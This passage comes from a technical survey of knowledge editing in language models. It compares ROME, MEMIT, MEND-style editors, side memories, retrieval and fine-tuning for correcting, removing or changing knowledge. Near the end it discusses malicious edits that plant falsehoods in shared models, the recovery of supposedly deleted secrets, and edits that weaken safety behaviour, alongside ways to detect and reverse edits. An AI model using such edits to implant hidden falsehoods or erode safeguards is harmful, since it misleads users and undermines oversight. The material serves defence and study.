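The comparison with prompting also depends on the model. Qwen2.5 1.5B makes better use of a fact in its prompt, and PropMEND scored only slightly higher than prompting on familiar questions, 64.0% to 63.1%. When both the entities and the relations were new, prompting scored 51.9% and PropMEND 17.7%. The experiments cover single edits and short answers. In preliminary tests with longer answers, PropMEND tended to make the model's writing worse.

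Training an editor on the consequences of edits is promising for someone who will make many edits of one known kind, such as changes of citizenship, and can list in advance the related questions the edited model should answer correctly. But it gives little reason to expect an editor trained on one set of consequences to handle those of a different kind of edit.

### The right answers after a false or partial edit

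Every check so far assumes that someone knows the right answer. That assumption is safe for the capital of Trudeau's country, because New Zealand's capital is Wellington whatever else is true of him. The right answer is less clear when the edited model is asked whether he was prime minister of Canada. He could have held two passports and still been prime minister, or he could have moved to Wellington as a child and never entered Canadian politics.

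Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this difficulty belongs to the editing problem itself. Philosophers know it as the problem of belief revision, which concerns how a rational person should change their beliefs on learning something new. The argument can be put as follows:

- An edit is supposed to leave the model's answers consistent with the new fact.
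- What else a rational person should conclude from a new fact depends on their other beliefs, and several conclusions may fit equally well.
- An edit request contains only a prompt and an answer.
- The request therefore often fails to determine which other answers are right.

Their example of a partial edit also involves Trudeau. Suppose a reliable source reports that he and Barack Obama are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both citizens of a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the actual world, but it is often unclear which one that is. An edit that only removes a fact has the same problem, because specifying that Trudeau is not Canadian doesn't determine what nationality he has instead.

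A rational response also depends on background beliefs. People will take the New Zealand edit as adding a citizenship if they think dual citizenship is common, and as replacing one if they think it is rare. A tester would need to know which of these beliefs the edited model encodes before marking it wrong. The request also gives no source, although people rightly treat a claim differently depending on who makes it.

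Hase and colleagues question whether a language model has beliefs to revise. A model trained on the writing of many people may imitate different authors in different contexts. If an edit works in one context and fails in another, it might have changed only what one imitated author would say. Or the model might be more like a database, in which case keeping its contents consistent is the developers' job.

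This argument applies to consequences that are only likely, and to edits that contradict much of what the model has learned. Most editing tests use false edits of this kind because they are easy to generate. QAEdit and the real-world part of MQuAKE avoid some of the problem by inserting true facts. The argument does not excuse the poor results on MQuAKE, because its questions have definite answers once the edited facts are given.

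### An artificial world with known answers

To measure failures on the likely consequences of an edit, Hase and colleagues built a dataset for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and wrote them as simple sentences, with some false versions mixed in as noise. Some properties depended on others, so that a person's place of birth, for example, affected their probable citizenship. They then trained a small 83-million-parameter transformer on these sentences until it had memorised more than 90% of the facts.

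A Bayesian model, which works out probabilities by counting sentences, supplied the answers to compare it with. For a person $s$ it calculates

$$p(\text{citizenship} \mid s) = \sum_{b} p(\text{citizenship} \mid \text{birthplace } b)\; p(b \mid s).$$

Suppose an edit moves someone's birthplace from Ottawa to Wellington with a probability of 95%, and leaves 5% on Ottawa. If 90% of people born in Wellington are New Zealand citizens, and 2% of those born in Ottawa, the new probability that this person is a New Zealander is

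$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.856.$$

The edited transformer should give about the same figure. Hase and colleagues tested 5,000 edits made with rank-one fine-tuning of MLP matrices. The results are therefore not direct evidence about MEND or ROME, though the researchers cite studies in which this kind of fine-tuning was competitive with ROME.

The edits succeeded every time, and answers about other people hardly changed. But when a second fact about the same person should have changed, accuracy on that fact fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it, because the model kept giving the old answer. For example, after one edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. The model also did not accept the edited sentence when it was followed by the words "is true".

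The 1% result may look worse than it is, for two reasons. First, the transformer was tiny and handled words such as "not" and "or" badly even before any edit, so a larger model might do better, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. Second, the Bayesian model predicts a person's occupation from their university alone and ignores what the training sentences said about that person's occupation. Somebody who had read several times that Coates was a producer could reasonably go on believing it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. Hase and colleagues say that other Bayesian models are possible, and under one that gave weight to those sentences, the transformer's unchanged answer would sometimes count as correct.

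## Deciding when an edit is the right repair

Besides editing a model's weights, a user can repair it by putting the right information in the prompt, letting the system search a list of facts, or fine-tuning the model. The best choice depends on whether the goal is to correct one fact, keep thousands of facts current, remove information or change a general behaviour.

### Correcting one outdated fact

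For a single outdated answer, such as the name of a prime minister, the simplest repair is to state the correct fact in the prompt. In tests of ripple effects, this usually worked better than editing the weights, and it is easy to undo. Editing the weights makes more sense when the model has to work without added text, for instance when other people will download it and write their own prompts.

In that case, ROME suits the job better than MEND because it needs no trained editor. Neither method is reliable without a check, since many single edits by both failed when the edited models generated free-form answers. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as ROME in the same test.

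Even one edit can damage a model's writing. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) made separate ROME edits to several models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 17.8 to an average of 44.5 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in the newer Llama 3.2 3B. A few of the edits each pushed perplexity past one million, the kind of collapse that the faulty version of ROME's code can cause.

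Anyone who makes a ROME edit should save its column $c$ and row $r$ so they can undo the edit later. Subtracting $cr^\top$ from the edited matrix restores the original weights, apart from rounding.

### Keeping thousands of facts current

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built the WikiBigEdit dataset to test updates on real-world changes. They compared successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024, kept the facts that were new or different, and used a language model to turn them into 506,035 questions, split into eight instalments. Before any update, five open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters got roughly 82% of the questions wrong. The tests also include rewordings, questions in the voice of a character such as a pirate, and questions about similar facts that should stay the same.

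ROME, the corrected version of ROME and MEMIT all broke Llama 2 7B within a few hundred updates. WISE, which stores edits outside the original weights, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates.

Retrieval did best. The system stored each update as a question and answer, along with a vector that summarised the question. For each new question, it found the two stored questions with the closest vectors and added them, with their answers, to the prompt. It answered the updates almost perfectly, but that score means little because its memory contained the test questions. Its scores on the other questions are more informative. It correctly answered 78.64% of the rewordings and 66.16% of the questions in a character's voice. The search at most doubled the response time.

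Retrieval hardly helped with questions that combine two updates. Suppose one update is that the podcast is named after the iPod, and another is that Apple makes the iPod. The question "Who makes the product that the podcast is named after?" does not mention the iPod, so the search tends to miss the second fact. The search found both facts for only about 10% of such questions, and even then the models were poor at combining them. A system that searched again after finding the first fact might do better. Accuracy on rewordings of older updates also declined as the memory filled up.

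Thede and colleagues compared these methods with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. LoRA learned new facts well for about 100,000 updates, but then its accuracy fell to the unedited model's level or below. Blending the newly trained matrices with the earlier ones after each batch of updates prevented most of this decline. The blended version outperformed every specialised editor tested and took no longer to answer than the original model.

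The comparison omits MEND-style editors, as well as AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. It is strong evidence for choosing retrieval over ROME, MEMIT and WISE, but weaker evidence for choosing it over newer editors.

### Side memories

A side memory stores edits outside the base model's weights and applies one only when a new prompt matches it. SERAC (Mitchell et al., 2022) uses a classifier to check whether a stored edit covers the prompt. If one does, a smaller model answers instead of the base model. GRACE stores a hidden state from each edit prompt as a key. If a new prompt's hidden state falls within a set distance of a key, GRACE replaces a layer's output with the value stored with that key. WISE trains a second set of weights on the edits and uses a router to choose between them and the original weights.

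The hard part is recognising a reworded question without also matching unrelated ones. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, start from GRACE's design but scale every key to length one, so that only its direction counts. Before looking for a match, HoReN moves the new prompt's vector $q$ slightly towards the keys that resemble it. With the keys as the rows of $K$, and $\mathrm{norm}$ for scaling a vector to length one,

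$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\,qK^\top), \qquad q' = \mathrm{norm}\big((1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\,\mathrm{norm}(pK)\big),$$

where $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. If the dot product of $q'$ with the closest key exceeds a threshold, HoReN adds that edit's stored value to the layer's output.

For example, if the two keys are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and a reworded prompt has $q = (0.8, 0.6)$, the softmax puts 98% of its weight on the first key, and the step moves the prompt to about $(0.83, 0.55)$. With a threshold of 0.82, the prompt matches the first edit only after the step. HoReN takes the step only once because repeating it many times would pull even unrelated prompts towards a stored edit.

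The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 zsRE edits, made one after another.

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| UltraEdit | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Fang and colleagues define locality as giving the same answer as the unedited model. This may be why UltraEdit looks much worse here than in the comparison by Ma and colleagues, where accuracy on unrelated questions hardly fell.

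After 50,000 zsRE edits, all three of HoReN's scores were still above 0.89. WikiBigEdit was harder because its unrelated questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts. With 500 to 3,000 of those edits, HoReN's generality was about 0.76 and its locality was between 0.63 and 0.68, while AlphaEdit's locality was below 0.27.

HoReN's memory grows by about 4.08 million parameters per 1,000 edits, so 50,000 edits add about 204 million, or 2.5% of an 8-billion-parameter model. This memory is an extra module that has to be run with the model. Fang and colleagues did not compare HoReN with ordinary retrieval, so it is unclear what it gains over a search that adds text to the prompt.

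### Fine-tuning on the whole list

*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that fine-tuning with two small modifications matched or outperformed specialised editors on large batches. One was to compute the loss on the new answer but not the prompt.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame much of fine-tuning's poor record on the order of training. Earlier researchers had trained the model on each fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next and never returned. Standard fine-tuning goes through the whole list of facts several times. With 1,000 zsRE edits, changing only the order raised one method's efficacy from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral 7B. Updating the weights on several facts at once then reduced the damage to general abilities.

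They also fine-tuned 160 parts of Llama 3, one at a time. Tuning nearly any of them could teach the model the facts, but the choice of part affected how well the model handled reworded prompts and kept its general abilities. Their final method, LocFT-BF, changes a single layer or a single MLP matrix.

The next table gives their results after 3,000 zsRE edits. The models wrote their answers freely, and "general" is the average score on five benchmarks, including mathematics and translation.

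| Method | Llama 3 8B: edit prompt | Rewording | General | Mistral 7B: edit prompt | Rewording | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | – | 57.3 | – | – | 44.8 |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 18.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 15.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 | 26.1% | 19.5% | 21.3 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9 | 40.4% | 23.4% | 44.2 |
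| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 98.9% | 49.6% | 42.7 |

LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, and took less than a second per edit. It was weaker on reworded prompts, succeeding on only 11.8% of them on CounterFact with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. Yang and colleagues report that training on extra versions of each prompt helps a great deal.

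The results also weaken the case for choosing UltraEdit over RLEdit. UltraEdit beat RLEdit in nearly every comparison in Ma and colleagues' tests, but here it had higher efficacy in only five of the nine combinations.

Yang and colleagues scaled LocFT-BF to 100,000 zsRE edits on Qwen2.5 72B. Efficacy was 99.8%, generality was 57.6%, and the general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. The method keeps every earlier edit and retrains on the whole list when new ones arrive, so although they call the edits sequential, it faces an easier problem than an editor that receives each fact once. This is a fair advantage for most users, who would keep the list anyway. But at the 0.27 seconds per edit measured on Llama 3, retraining on 100,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours, which is reasonable once a week but not after every correction.

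A larger gap is that Yang and colleagues did not measure locality. Mathematics and translation benchmarks would not show that an edit about Gazi University had also made the model place the Turkish Red Crescent in Glasgow. The study also left retrieval out of its comparison.

Someone who maintains thousands of facts should therefore try retrieval first, if the system has time to search before each answer. If it does not, fine-tuning on the complete list is better supported by evidence than MEND, ROME or MEMIT. UltraEdit and RLEdit remain useful when each update has to be in the weights within seconds, provided the user tests them on the particular model.

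### Removing private or dangerous information

Removal is harder than correction because the old answer has to become unavailable, not just less likely. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether ROME could do this for facts in GPT-J. They counted a deletion as a failure if the old answer appeared among 20 candidates, because a phone number is not private if someone can find it by trying a few numbers.

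By this standard, testers recovered the answer 38% of the time when they had access to the model's internal states and 29% of the time when they could only ask questions. Changing the editing objective lowered the 38% to 2.4%, but the changed objectives worked less well against kinds of test they weren't designed for. Patil and colleagues found no defence that worked against every kind of test.

Holmov and colleagues later recovered more of the original answers by training one mask that switches off a small share of the weights in an edited matrix. The same mask made the original answer more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of ROME and MEMIT edits it had not been trained on. They conclude that these editors suppress old facts rather than overwriting them.

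Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained an addition to the model's input without changing the edited weights. It restored the original model's top answer for 80% of unseen edits, averaged over three models and five direct editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. A version made of ordinary text restored it for 49%. Training the addition required 1,000 known edits, and the stronger version also needed access to the original model, so these rates reflect what a well-equipped auditor could do more than what a casual user could. The original model's top answer is also sometimes a wrong guess, so restoring it does not always recover a fact. Even so, passing the usual efficacy test is not enough for an edit to count as a deletion.

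These experiments used direct editors. MEND has its own weakness, because in GPT models it changes only the last three blocks. For any given prompt, the edit leaves the hidden states before those blocks unchanged, including any trace of the old answer in them.

An editor can also insert a refusal instead of a new fact. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with methods designed for unlearning, which means removing what a model learned from particular data. One of these methods, gradient difference, raises the loss on answers the model should forget and lowers it on answers it should keep. The table shows how much the models' answers overlapped with the correct ones after an attempt to make them forget 40 facts.

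| Method | Llama 2 7B: facts to forget | Llama 2 7B: facts to keep | Mistral 7B: facts to forget | Mistral 7B: facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

AlphaEdit did better than gradient difference on Llama 2, while on Mistral it kept more of the answers it was meant to keep but forgot less of what it was meant to forget. ROME destroyed both the answers to be forgotten and those to be kept. Joining several questions into one edit with a shared refusal let ROME and MEMIT handle longer lists. When the facts came from recent fine-tuning rather than the original training, AlphaEdit preserved much less, with an overlap of 0.25 on the facts to keep in Llama 2, against 0.80 for gradient difference.

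These scores measure what a model writes, and a model that refuses to answer may still contain the information. Retraining without the data gives the strongest guarantee, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Output filters and limits on access to the weights can add protection while the model stays on its developer's servers, but they don't help once other people have the weights.

### Changing a general behaviour

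A direct editor has no natural way to change a tendency such as writing insults. ROME stores its new value under the key for a subject's last token, but insults can follow prompts about football, politics or cooking, and each subject produces a different key at the edited layer.

Averaging the keys of many such prompts would not solve the problem, because the average would consist largely of what ordinary prompts have in common. Changes along common directions do the most damage, as in the earlier worked example. The edit would also have no single new object to insert, because a civil reply about football uses different words from one about cooking.

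A MEND-style editor can accept the task, because it needs only an input, a desired output and the resulting gradient. The user could supply a provoking prompt and a civil reply. Whether the edit would also change replies to other provocations depends on the editor's training. Its practice edits would need to include provocations on other subjects instead of rewordings, along with harmless prompts whose replies should stay the same. Anyone who had collected that many examples could fine-tune the model on them directly.

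The original MEND, ROME and MEMIT papers tested edits that changed answers to questions, labels for claims and continuations of passages, not dispositions such as toxicity or deception. Wang and Veitch came closer to editing a disposition in their truthfulness experiments, but they edited attention heads and did not use MEND or ROME. The refusals in *Editing as Unlearning* are also a kind of behaviour, but the edits tied them to a fixed list of questions.

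Deception would be especially hard to repair by editing. Whether a statement deceives depends on what information the model has and what the listener will conclude, so a model could answer every edited prompt honestly and still mislead people in a new situation. Tests of such a repair therefore have to use situations that differ from the training examples.

Factual edits can also change behaviour by accident. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) tested edited models on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, and TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. With most editors, a few dozen edits were enough to weaken the models' safety behaviour, even in instruction-tuned models. A user who corrects only facts should still repeat the model's safety tests.

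The usual alternative to editing is further training on many examples or on people's ratings of replies, but this doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Patil and colleagues noted in 2023 that models trained on human feedback remained vulnerable to prompts designed to defeat the training.

### Detecting and reversing edits

Because CounterFact's new facts are all false, a high score also measures how well an editor plants falsehoods. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that edits appeal to malicious users because they take little compute, are widely available and are hard to notice. They also point out that people can upload and download altered models without anyone verifying them.

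An edit is easy to detect if the original weights are available. Subtracting them from the suspect model's weights shows a ROME edit as a rank-one difference in one matrix.

Without the original, an inspector can look for directions in which a matrix has an unusually strong effect. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms,

$$\hat W = \sum_i s_i\,a_i b_i^\top,$$

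where the singular values $s_i$ give the strength of each term. In the earlier worked example, the original matrix was the identity, whose singular values are both 1. ROME's edit changed it to

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 1.6\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values of about 2.27 and 0.62. The stronger term's row direction is about $(0.58, 0.82)$, fairly close to the direction of the edit's own row, $(0.24, 0.97)$.

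*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern in real ROME edits. In GPT models, the strongest term alone closely approximated the edit, while in Llama 3 the edit was spread over several strong terms. Removing the strongest terms removed the edit and brought back the original answers. This also deletes some of the original matrix, but losing a few terms out of thousands may matter little. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses how to undo particular edits while keeping others.

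An inspector can also check whether a particular fact has been edited. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained simple classifiers on hidden states and output probabilities, and the classifiers reliably recognised facts edited by two direct and two learned editors. They did not determine whether a model had been edited at all, so the inspector has to know which fact to check.

The original answer is often still recoverable after an edit, so editing is a poor way to delete secrets. Reversal helps against malicious edits for the same reason.

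### Choosing a repair

The tests in the last column should use freely written answers and the same model that users will receive.

| Job | Method | What it needs | Main risk | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outdated fact | State it in the prompt | Control of the prompt | The model fails to use the fact | Questions that depend on the fact |
| One outdated fact, without control of the prompt | Corrected ROME, or fine-tuning | The weights; for ROME, also the subject's name and $C$ | Damage to similar facts or to fluency | Rewordings, neighbouring subjects and perplexity |
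| Thousands of facts, with time to search | Retrieval | An up-to-date list of facts | The search misses a fact | Rewordings of old and new facts, and two-step questions |
| Thousands of facts, without time to search | Fine-tuning on the whole list | The weights, every earlier edit and regular computing time | Failure on rewordings and unnoticed damage to similar facts | Rewordings, neighbouring subjects and general benchmarks |
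| Many edits, with the original weights unchanged | A side memory such as HoReN | An extra module and growing storage | Missed or false matches | Rewordings, and unrelated prompts that resemble the edits |
| A stream of updates that must enter the weights quickly | UltraEdit or RLEdit | The weights; for RLEdit, also practice edits | Results that vary widely between models | Old edits, new edits and general benchmarks after each round |
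| Private or dangerous information | Retraining without it; failing that, unlearning or refusal edits, with limits on access | A precise list of what to remove | Someone recovers the information | Independent attempts at recovery, with and without the weights |
| A general behaviour | Fine-tuning on varied examples | Examples of what to change and what to keep | The change holds only for familiar prompts | New situations, safety tests and general benchmarks |
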